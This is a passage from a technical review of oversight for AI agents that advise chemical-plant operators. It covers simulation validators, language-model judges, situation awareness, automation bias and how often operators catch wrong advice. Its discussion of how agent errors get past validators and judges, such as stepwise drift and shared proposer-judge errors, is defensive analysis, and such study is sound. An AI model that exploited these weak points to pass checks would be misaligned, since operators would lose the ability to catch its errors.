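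These differences are small and come from single runs, so a gap of one or two stops may be chance. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped design ADMIT, so an independent test is desirable. The study's dollar figures add little to the stop counts, because a fixed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for about 90% of the loss without agents.

In seven scenarios, most arrangements failed: three with a leaking drum and four in which the condenser lost most of its cooling. For the four cooling cases, the researchers searched a list of single actions for one that would keep the simulated plant within its limits and found none. A combination of actions or extra equipment might work. If neither does, the useful recommendation is to escalate or shut down in an orderly way, and a validator cannot improve the choice by rejecting more proposals.

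### How fast the faults became trips

The researchers also ran each scenario with no agent and left the faults in place. The first fault always began at ten minutes, so subtracting ten from the trip time gives the time available. These were the fastest:

| Faults | Minutes from first fault to trip |
|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | 6.9 |
| Condenser cooling loss, reflux pump stops, drum leaks | 9.3 |
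| Condenser cooling loss, reflux pump stops | 10.4 |
| Condenser cooling loss, false pressure reading, reflux pump stops | 10.4 |
| Reactor heater stuck on high, product pump stops | 11.9 |
| Hydrogen vent restricted, reflux pump stops | 11.9 |
| Product pump stops | 12.4 |
| Condenser cooling loss | 13.2 |
| Hydrogen vent restricted, product and bottoms pumps stop | 14.9 |

Another nine scenarios took between 36 minutes and just over three hours to reach a plant stop, and two never reached one. A later fault can leave less time than the table shows. In the case with the restricted vent and the reflux pump, the pump stopped five minutes after the first fault, which again left 6.9 minutes before the plant stopped.

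The experiment paused the plant while the agent and validator worked, so its results don't include the effect their delay would have in a real plant. GPT-5 nano, making one decision per fault, took an average of 28 seconds per decision with fixed rules and 118 seconds with simulation. Mistral 7B with simulation took 405 seconds on the researchers' hardware. If the reflux pump stopped and the agent started work at once, an average decision by Mistral would be ready about ten seconds before the trip. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules would leave more than six minutes, in which the operator would have to check the recommendation and the flow would have to recover.

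This fault does not need the slow validator, because the usual remedy is to start the spare pump, which a simple automatic control can do.

### A simulator that knows too much

OperAItor's simulator was an exact copy of the plant, including its current state and any active faults. A simulator at a real plant would have to estimate the state from instruments and might leave out the fault, as Alhazmi's did. OperAItor therefore tested simulation under nearly ideal conditions, but simulation still did no better overall than fixed rules, which need no process model.

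In their study of the mixing unit and the cooled reactor, Vyas and colleagues suggest allowing for uncertainty, for instance by recalibrating the model as the plant runs or by using ranges instead of single values. A plant could simulate the drum proposal both with and without a leak, and pass it only if both forecasts were acceptable. This would catch more errors but take longer and reject more useful actions.

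### A judge that shares the proposer's errors

The language-model judge used written criteria, including whether an action addressed the suspected fault, moved the process in the right direction and kept it away from trip limits. Even so, stops rose from nine to 11 for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions and from 13 to 15 for Llama. The judge approved some actions that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped.

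In one run, the reactor's hydrogen vent became restricted. The agent repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint, with the judge's approval, until the reflux drum ran low and tripped the plant. The simulation validator selected a different response, which kept the plant running. A reviewer that focuses on the faulty reactor can easily miss a problem developing in the column.

Using the same model to propose and to judge makes such errors more likely to pass. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of proposals are wrong and an independent judge misses a fifth of those, so 2% of all proposals are wrong and still pass. If the judge makes the same error as the proposer in half of the wrong cases, it misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest, and the figure rises to 6%. A different model might share fewer errors, but it would still use the same description of the plant,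 so an operator should not treat agreement between two language models as two independent opinions.

More information did not reliably help either. In six scenarios where GPT-5 nano had failed, the researchers gave it and a larger model extra material such as an operating manual. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining.

### When the software rejects useful actions

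In OperAItor, ADMIT often rejected proposals because their records were incomplete or inconsistent. Some records omitted procedure steps, listed them in the wrong order, or cited evidence that was not in the ledger. ADMIT can therefore reject a good action because the agent recorded it badly. This may be why Qwen3 8B had one more stop with fixed rules than without validation.

T4 can also reject an action that would delay a trip without preventing it. Suppose the plant will trip in ten minutes if nobody acts, and a proposed cut in production would extend that to 25 minutes. T4 rejects the cut because the plant still crosses the limit, although the extra 15 minutes might be enough for a repair or an orderly shutdown. OperAItor's other simulation validator can accept such an action because it compares the action with waiting.

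A badly placed limit can cause far more rejections than bad advice does. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested an agent that proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Software simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal and checked the results against nine limits. If a proposal failed, the software used the last target it had accepted instead.

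The column's normal purity target was 99%, which was also the upper safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. This overlap caused 534 of the software's 590 interventions. In 221 of the 590, the software blocked the normal target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point, it rejected the normal target at the first step in all 50 runs, and each run ended because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

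Software like this would create nuisance alarms if it notified the operator of every rejection. Engineers should review the rejections afterwards and correct the limits. During an upset, the operator mainly needs to know when the agent has run out of attempts, because in OperAItor, for example, ADMIT then sends no new command.

### Errors that pass one step at a time

Rosenthal's agent sometimes let its target drift along with the column's purity. The software accepted each early proposal because the next 30 minutes looked stable and the column stayed within all nine limits. It intervened only after the drift had brought the column close to a limit. It then kept the error much smaller than in runs without the software, but did not bring the column back to the original target. The last accepted target had drifted too, and the software rejected the agent's attempt to return to the original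 one because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow.

T4 has a similar weakness, because it compares each action with waiting from the plant's current condition. An action that uses up 0.15 of the safety margin passes, so six such actions in a row could use up 0.9 of it.

Comparing each proposal with the original target, as well as with the current state, would expose this kind of drift sooner. Vyas and colleagues recommend in their tutorial that the forecast be compared continually with the plant's actual behavior while a slow action takes effect. Fixing the cause can also help. A one-line change to the prompt of Rosenthal's agent reduced the share of drifting runs from six in ten to none.

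### What remains for the operator

If engineers keep the rules up to date, an operator need not check again that the equipment exists, the setpoint is in range or the operating mode permits the change. Four questions remain that the software cannot settle:

- **Do the readings match the plant?** The ledger shows only where each reading came from.
- **Does the software lack some relevant fact?** Its data and rules may not yet reflect recent maintenance or a changed instrument.
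- **Did the previous action work?** If the plant did not respond as the simulation predicted, the diagnosis or the simulator may be wrong, and the next forecast deserves less trust.
- **Should the plant keep running?** OperAItor counts every plant stop as a failure, but in its four cooling-loss cases an orderly shutdown may have been the best option left.

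## What an operator must know to judge a recommendation

An operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant to judge whether the readings are right, whether the last action worked or whether the plant should keep running. This picture is called situation awareness, and the American engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. An operator can reach one level without the next. For example, they may see that a column's pressure is high without knowing why, or know why without realising that the column will trip in ten minutes.

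### One recommendation, level by level

Suppose an agent recommends "Cut feed by 10%. Cause: loss of cooling" for a distillation column that trips at 1.35 bar. The pressure reading is 1.15 bar and rising by 0.02 bar a minute. A loss of cooling in the condenser would explain the rise, because uncondensed vapour builds up. A faulty pressure gauge could produce the same reading, as could a stopped reflux pump if liquid has backed up into the condenser.

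| Level | What the operator needs to know | Where to look | What would count against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Whether the pressure is really rising | Column graphic: a second pressure gauge, temperatures | Only one gauge shows a rise |
| Perceive | Flow and temperature of the cooling water | Cooling-water graphic | Both are normal |
| Perceive | Reflux pump and drum level | Column graphic | The pump has stopped and the drum is filling |
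| Perceive | Recent maintenance | Shift log, work permits, radio | A crew has just worked on the gauge |
| Understand | Which fault explains all the readings | No single screen | A reading that a loss of cooling cannot explain |
| Understand | Whether less feed will mean less vapour | Heat input at the bottom of the column | The heat is staying the same |
| Anticipate | Time left before the trip | Pressure trend and trip limit | The cut will take too long to work |
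| Anticipate | Where the unused feed will go | Graphic for the unit upstream | A vessel there is nearly full |

The drum level helps an operator tell the two real faults apart. It tends to fall when cooling fails, because less liquid reaches the drum, and it rises when the pump stops.

The heat input is easier to overlook. Most of the vapour usually comes from the reboiler, a heater at the bottom of the column, so cutting the feed may do little unless the reboiler's heat is also reduced. It can even make the problem worse for a while, because with less cold feed to warm up, the same heat boils off more vapour. In that case, the agent's recommendation to cut the feed would be wrong even though its diagnosis was correct.

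The column will trip in ten minutes at the present rate. If the operator takes three minutes to check the advice and the cut takes another four to show an effect, the pressure will have reached 1.29 bar by the time anyone can tell whether the cut worked. That leaves three minutes to try something else, so the operator should have a second action ready before accepting the first.

The alarm list holds little of this information. To confirm a high-temperature alarm at the top of a column, an operator also needs the other column temperatures, the reflux flow and the reboiler temperature, none of which the list shows (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, 2017, *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*). The evidence may also be spread over several screens. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant whose alarm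 list gives each alarm's priority, time, tag and plant section. The operator switches between graphics for six sections. In one test scenario, a cooling-water fault in the heat-recovery section threatens to overheat the reactor, which is in another section.

### What a flood does to each level

When operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm, it is usually because they didn't detect the problem or diagnose it correctly, according to Stauffer and colleagues. It is much less common for an operator to know what to do but turn the wrong valve.

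Signal detection theory can explain why operators miss signals. It treats a signal and the background noise as two overlapping bell curves, and the operator reacts to anything above a chosen threshold. Suppose the curves are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is halfway between them. The operator then notices 84% of real signals and reacts to 16% of the noise. If an alarm flood halves the distance between the curves, and the operator still has time to react to only 16% of the noise, they notice only 50% of real signals. In the column example, the operator could miss the normal cooling-water flow that would have disproved the agent's diagnosis.

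Operators understand a plant upset less well when they focus on one unit. An operator trying to hold a column's pressure may not open the cooling-water graphic, even when the problem started in the cooling water. A single overview display of everything the operator is responsible for can help by showing which other areas have alarms.

An early diagnosis is also hard to give up. Stauffer and colleagues note that people tend to explain away cues that conflict with what they already believe, and can be slow to notice the mistake. At Toledo, several people kept believing that the fuel gas drum held water and amine. An agent that names a cause within a minute could settle the operator on that explanation before the operator has looked at anything else.

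Anticipation probably fails most easily, because it depends on the other two levels and on watching a trend for several minutes. An operator who sees 1.15 bar, handles ten alarms and then sees 1.23 bar may not stop to work out from the two readings that only six minutes are left.

### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens, ask the operator questions and compare the answers with the simulator's record. For the column, they might ask for the drum level, the reason for the rising pressure, and which limit the plant will reach first if nobody acts. Ikuma, Harvey and colleagues (2014), in *A guide for assessing control room operator performance*, used the technique with petrochemical control-room tasks at three levels of workload.

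SAGAT tests what operators remember, so it can underrate someone who does not remember a value but could find it in two seconds. Freezing the simulation to ask questions also interrupts the work, which makes it hard to measure awareness and the response to a failure in the same run. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) measured them in separate trials.

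SAGAT has a further problem with AI advice because it scores whether an operator's belief is true but not where the belief came from. An operator who answers "loss of cooling" may have worked it out from the readings or copied it from the agent's summary. If every summary in a trial is correct, operators who believe the agent without checking will score well, even though they could not have caught an error. Researchers therefore need to include some wrong summaries and score those cases separately.

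Amazu and colleagues used two other methods. In SPAM, researchers ask questions while the displays stay in view and usually time the answers. In SART, people rate their own awareness. Self-ratings are easy to collect but can miss the most dangerous case, in which people don't know they have misunderstood. The Toledo board operator who thought the evening was a "normal upset" might have given a high rating.

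In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), the same team looked for signs of awareness in simulator logs of how quickly people reacted, which alarms they acknowledged and how many graphics they opened. A real plant could collect such data without interrupting anyone, but the data are ambiguous, because an operator who opens five graphics may be cross-checking the advice carefully or may be lost.

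### What happens to people who monitor automation

Kaber and Endsley classify monitoring, supervising, and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as work outside the control loop. They argue that people in these roles lose track of the process, trust the computer too much and let their manual skills decay. An operator who approves an agent's recommendations is in this position, even though no recommendation takes effect without the operator's consent.

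Endsley tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the expert system failed, people with lower awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended greatly on how much control they had kept before the failure.

Kaber and Endsley then compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. In some trials the computer suddenly handed over control for a minute at a time, and in others the simulation froze for SAGAT questions.

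The students cleared the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer developed options together. In another arrangement, the computer generated the options, the student chose one and the computer carried it out, much like an agent that asks for approval. Performance was not significantly different when the computer also made the choice, so human approval had no measurable benefit in this task. But clearing boxes is far simpler than diagnosing a problem in a plant. Each student also did only two trials of each kind, so on average at most six people tried each arrangement.

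*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) apparently reports the same experiment. It found that awareness was higher when the computer made the decisions, which seems to contradict the 1995 result.

### The dispute over the "lumberjack effect"

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, a group that included the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch found that more automation improves performance while the automation works and makes performance worse when it fails. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

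Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the group compared rankings instead. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if a result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it shows no consistent direction.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
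| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the direction is, not how much awareness people lose. The average for awareness also combines widely different results. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The 1995 experiment scored −0.84, and the one with the coloured boxes scored +0.60.

The group found a stronger pattern where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90. The individual results indicate that only two experiments contributed to this average, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. If the pattern holds, it would matter a great deal for AI agents, because a recommendation crosses the same boundary.

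Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have run realistic simulator studies for about 20 years, doubt that the effect occurs in real control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none of the three found that automation affected it.

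In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They report that as more of a procedure was automated, crews became more aware and handled faults no worse. Their 2018 article, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for awareness. This is a large effect, meaning the level of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

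Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation never failed, because the fault was in a plant valve and the computerised procedure kept working correctly. They also object that the researchers asked crews which measurements were important, but not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each group, the experiment could also have missed an effect on how crews handled faults. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved with more automation.

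Both results could be correct. The nuclear experiment suggests that reliable automation can help trained crews follow a fault in the plant. But a check on AI advice has to work when the advice is wrong, and the experiment did not test that. Wickens and colleagues agree that it is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces.

Researchers differ on how firmly the evidence shows that more reliable automation leaves people less aware and less able to take over. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls this trade-off a "conundrum". Johnson (2025) takes it as established, whereas Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings about drivers as mixed. A plant should not assume that its operators will lose awareness by a predictable amount, or that their experience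 will prevent this.

### Fewer alarms or fewer actions?

Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, tested two ways to help operators during an upset. Eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant took part, using a detailed simulator of their own process. They used three alarm designs, each with and without software that carried out routine actions.

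Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, written by members of the team, describes four of the six combinations. A refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps. The operator also had to find a valve that had stayed open although the screen showed it as closed.

The original alarm system produced about 250 alarms. A state-based system, which hides alarms that are expected in the plant's current condition, produced about five. An application called "safe park" reduced the number of control moves the operator had to make from about 120 without automation to about eight.

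Operators reported a lower workload with either improvement, but only safe park clearly reduced flaring, the burning of excess gas. With the state-based alarms, operators flared about as much gas as with the original alarms.

The researchers counted the gas flared from the first alarm until the operator identified the stuck valve, so the total partly measures how long that took. On that reading, removing 112 moves helped operators find the valve much sooner, while removing 245 alarms made little difference. Even spread over the longest, 45-minute scenario, 120 moves would mean one about every 22 seconds, which leaves little time to consider whether the screen is right. But safe park may instead have reduced the flaring by isolating the plant faster, whether or not anyone found the valve.

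The experiment did not measure situation awareness directly, and 11 operators are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the alarm design. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, so they were looking for a fault that operators in a real upset might never suspect.

The result still matters for AI agents. An agent that only summarises alarms saves the operator some reading, but the operator must still make all 120 moves. An agent that carries out a tested sequence after one approval is more like safe park, and may improve awareness more by giving the operator time to look around. Asking for approval of each move separately would lose most of that benefit.

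### Does an agent's summary restore awareness?

The case for a summary is strongest at the first level, perception, because a summary can bring together readings from several graphics when the operator has no time to open them. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) note that alarm summary displays do not fully support operators during floods, so an agent does not have to be perfect to improve on them. A summary can also help with anticipation if it includes a forecast and the distance to each trip limit, as the one in Alhazmi's study does.

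The objection to relying on the agent's summary is that the operator then judges the agent's advice against the agent's own account of the plant. If the agent has wrongly diagnosed a loss of cooling, its summary will probably highlight the rising pressure and omit the normal cooling-water flow. The advice will look sensible because it fits the summary. The operator may feel well informed and be less able to catch the mistake than someone who knows they don't understand what is happening.

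An agent's summary gives the operator no independent evidence about a diagnosis if it supports the diagnosis every time, right or wrong. Suppose the agent's diagnoses are right 80% of the time. After the operator reads such a summary, the probability that this diagnosis is right is still 80%.

Now suppose the operator looks at the cooling-water flow. Say that it is low in 95% of real cooling losses and in 10% of the cases where the agent is wrong. The odds after seeing a low flow are

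4 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 38 to one

or about 97%. After seeing a normal flow, they are

4 × 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.22 to one

or about 18%. One well-chosen reading can therefore settle most of the question, while a long and fluent summary may settle none of it.

An agent's summary is evidence if the agent reports any readings that contradict its diagnosis, but the operator has to know that it does this reliably. A summary can also mislead without any error of reasoning, as Alhazmi's did by leaving out how far the product was from its target.

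Recent work gives the sceptics some support but does not settle the matter. Amazu and colleagues divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups, one of which had an AI support system. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, including the one with AI. However, these ratings measured helpfulness, not awareness, and the system recommended actions instead of summarising the plant. The superficial reviewing described in *Looks Fine to Me* is also a warning, but those users were not running a plant.

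A summary seems more useful for helping the operator find evidence than as evidence itself. In the column example, it could show the most likely alternative to a loss of cooling beside the live instrument reading that would distinguish the two. The operator would still avoid most of the searching and could see within seconds that the cooling water was flowing normally.

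## How often people catch wrong advice

A normal cooling-water reading can expose a wrong diagnosis, but only if the operator looks at it and believes it. In experiments, people caught between almost none and about four-fifths of errors. They checked less when they were busy and when errors were rare. No published trial appears to have measured how often working operators catch errors during an alarm flood, so a plant has to estimate it from less realistic tests.

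### The control-room trials

The closest trial is the one that Amazu and colleagues ran in the simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly students, had an hour of training and then an hour to handle three faults, using one of four set-ups:

- unsorted alarms and paper procedures
- alarms coloured by priority, and paper procedures
- prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures
- prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI support

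The AI support combined a probability model of the plant with software that had learned control settings by trial and error. It did not use a language model. It detected the fault, warned what might follow and gave a shorter list of steps than the standard procedure.

The last two set-ups differ only in the AI support, so comparing them isolates its effect:

| Fault | Alarm flood? | Effect of adding AI support |
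|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller fails | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | No | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings |
| Reactor cooling control fails | Yes | No clear gain |

In the alarm flood, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator repaired the cooling. AI support made no significant difference to how many succeeded. Prioritising the alarms seemed to reduce errors (p = 0.034, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). But the researchers made nearly 100 comparisons, and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The gains from AI in the two easier scenarios are too consistent to be due to chance.

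The evidence on workload is mixed. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 41 participants with and without AI support. Those with support had smaller pupils, a sign of lower mental effort, but their pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. They also reported less frustration, but rated their overall workload about the same.

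The results on situation awareness conflict. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI support increased awareness among 47 participants. Yet when the team asked questions during the scenarios, people with AI support scored lower than those without it, though both groups rated their own awareness similarly. The researchers suggest that working through the usual procedure takes longer but gives people a better understanding of the situation.

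The trial did not measure how often participants caught wrong advice, because the researchers never planted any. The AI system did sometimes need a second attempt. When the nitrogen supply failed, for example, it first diagnosed a faulty controller and changed the diagnosis ten seconds later because the flow was still low. But a participant who followed every instruction would still have done well.

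Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure, so they relied on it mainly when they had little time to check its advice.

Other participants tried to follow both the AI and the procedure, but stopped using the AI when the two seemed to conflict. Comparing advice with a procedure is sensible, but here it could lead people to reject correct advice. The comparison would be easier if the AI showed the procedure step behind each recommendation.

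During the flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. A rule that operators should check only the most important recommendations may be just as hard to follow.

Nuclear and power-grid research also seems to lack data on how operators respond to wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues describe a nuclear experiment in which decision support reduced errors by 25% among 32 graduate students, but that average does not show how they responded when the advice was wrong. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* reports that the grid operator TenneT already uses an advisory tool called GridOptions, but the study is about improving communication between operators and AI and does not test faulty recommendations.

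### When the diagnosis is wrong

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Berlin researchers Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) directly tested how people handle wrong diagnoses. They used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and designed the task to resemble control-room work. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm sounds and an automated aid names the cause. The participant then orders a repair. To check most diagnoses, the participant must open two to four readings, each visible for only ten seconds.

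In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had generally not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the people who did a full check accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people end up following wrong advice. In the distillation column example, where an agent wrongly diagnoses a loss of cooling, they would look like this:

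- **An incomplete check:** the operator never opens the cooling-water graphic.
- **Discounted evidence:** the operator sees a normal flow but decides that the meter must be wrong.
- **Looking without seeing:** the operator reads the normal flow but does not register that it contradicts the agent.

Requiring operators to open the graphic before they can press "accept" would help only with the incomplete check. For the other two, the screen could show what the reading should be if the diagnosis is right. A normal flow is harder to overlook or explain away when it appears next to "expected: low".

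In an experiment with 56 engineering students, the students showed automation bias with all three aids tested, which left them different amounts of work. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and a third carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. Making operators carry out a recommendation by hand may therefore do little to make them question it.

An earlier experiment found that people spent more time checking an aid that would act unless they vetoed it. This seems to favour giving operators a veto, though the people in the experiment may have checked more simply because the aid gave them a fixed period in which to veto.

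People who had seen the aid fail in training relied on it less, and a failure affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training does not prevent it. Both findings can be true if seeing failures reduces the bias without removing it.

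### Checking with more to do

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) shows how this affects checking. In four experiments, 256 people inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant with the help of a warning system. A red light meant a container needed correcting and a green light meant it was fine, but either could be wrong. Participants also earned points by ordering chemicals.

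In the first experiment participants could not check the lights. In the second, they could open an image that always showed the true state of the container. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The third experiment made the check longer, and the fourth added another task. This table compares the second and fourth experiments:

| Signal | How often it was wrong | Response with one other task | Response with two other tasks |
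|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 90% | Usually checked | Usually ignored |
| Red light | 30% | Usually checked | Usually accepted unchecked |
| Red light | 10% | Usually accepted unchecked | Usually accepted unchecked |
| Green light | 7% | About 40% checked | About 9% checked |

The share of green lights that people checked is the clearest measure of what they miss when they are busier. Because the image always showed whether there was a fault, this share is roughly the share of hidden faults they would find. Adding one more task reduced it from about two in five to one in eleven. When only 2% of green lights were wrong, participants with one other task checked almost none. Operators in an alarm flood are likewise unlikely to check an agent's report that there is no problem.

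Red lights are more like recommendations to act. When participants had two other tasks to do, they usually accepted red lights without checking them, even when nearly a third were wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite two other studies in which people under a higher workload also complied more with decision aids that were right only 60% to 70% of the time.

When each check took about 14 seconds instead of eight, people checked red lights only slightly less often. The extra task had a larger effect. If this holds in control rooms, giving operators less to do would improve checking more than shortening each check by a few seconds. But the experiment tested only very short checks, so its results may not apply to checks that take several minutes.

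Studies of modern AI also find that people have trouble catching its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but produced no significant gain on the ones it got wrong. Participants who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. This is a risk for plants that want an agent to refer only its uncertain cases to the operator, because its suggestions are least reliable in those cases.

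People may resist wrong advice better if they make up their own minds first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public and had participants make an identification before they saw the AI's. Participants switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are low, but the task differed from control-room work, and the study did not test whether people notice what an AI leaves out. Operators in an alarm flood will also rarely have time to reach a diagnosis before the agent does.

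### Why skipping the check usually pays

A check takes time whether or not the recommendation is wrong, but saves trouble only when it is. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of wrong recommendations, and that each one it misses costs the operator 30 minutes of extra work. If a share *q* of recommendations is wrong, checking saves the operator time only when

*q* × 0.8 × 30 > 2

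which means that more than about 8% must be wrong. At 5%, the average check takes two minutes and saves 1.2.

For the plant, checking is worthwhile at a much lower error rate, because one wrong recommendation could cause an explosion. But operators learn from what usually happens, and following advice unchecked usually turns out well, even when the advice is wrong. In Alhazmi's simulations, only one of 42 needless interventions did serious harm.

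In the container experiments, when red lights were wrong at least half the time, participants who could check them completed nearly a fifth less of their other work than those who could not (about 61 orders compared with 75). Checking also did little for accuracy when the lights were right 90% of the time. Participants responded correctly to 87% of them, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every one. They may have missed some because they didn't answer within the five seconds allowed.

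Even an operator who checks the evidence every time will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. When most recommendations are right, an odd reading usually doesn't mean the recommendation is wrong, so the operator needs stronger evidence before rejecting it.

Signal detection theory can put numbers on this. As before, take two bell curves that are two standard deviations apart, one for how suspicious right recommendations look and one for wrong ones. Suppose the operator rejects whatever looks more suspicious than a threshold, and sets the threshold to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a needless rejection equally. The share of errors caught is then

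Φ(1 − ½ ln((1 − *q*)/*q*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 1,000 recommendations, this gives:

| Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84% | 79 |
| 250 | 67% | 82 |
| 100 | 46% | 54 |
| 50 | 32% | 34 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |

The operator is equally skilled and attentive in every row. Once no more than a quarter of recommendations are wrong, a more accurate agent still makes the plant safer, because fewer errors get through in total. But when only 1% are wrong, the operator catches just one error in ten, and the plant's safety depends almost entirely on the agent.

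Management could tell operators that accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. If 1% of recommendations were wrong, an operator who followed this rule would catch about 44% of the errors. For every 1,000 recommendations, the operator would reject about four wrong ones and 16 right ones. Four out of five rejections would be mistaken, and an operator who has to justify each rejection may soon stop rejecting recommendations.

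Many experiments include far more errors than a plant would tolerate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, a level taken from earlier studies. In the table, an operator catches 67% of errors when 25% of recommendations are wrong, but only 32% when 5% are wrong. Operators at a plant with an accurate agent will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in such experiments.

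### The case for advice that people rarely reject

An agent can be worth using even if operators catch few of its mistakes. Suppose that operators working alone choose the wrong response in 20 of 100 upsets, while an agent is wrong in five. If the operator catches one of those five, mistakes fall from 20 to four, and if the operator catches none, they still fall to five. Operators recovered faster in the formaldehyde trial and made fewer errors in the nuclear one, which suggests that such gains are possible.

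The number of mistakes does not show how serious they are. The four that remain may include some that the operator would not have made alone, and one of them may be worse than all the mistakes the agent prevented. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots used aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. These pilots made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right but did worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behaviour contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying where the ice was.

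People can also trust advice too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI more common than over-reliance, and gives the example of judges who ignored helpful bail recommendations. The many participants in the formaldehyde trial who preferred the ordinary procedures fit this pattern. Training operators to doubt every recommendation could therefore reduce the agent's benefit to a plant, and rejecting good advice during a flood also wastes time.

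The best argument for optimism is that trained operators may do better than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about and had no stake in, so the workers had little reason to check carefully.

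Experienced operators also know which reading would settle a diagnosis, and they have more time to check it because they work faster. In the pipeline experiments, professionals handled a load of 20 alarms in ten minutes about twice as fast as students. But the pilots were also trained and doing their own job, and Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts too. Expertise probably helps most under a moderate load, and it can't help much once alarms take up all of an operator's time.

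### Which findings carry over to control rooms

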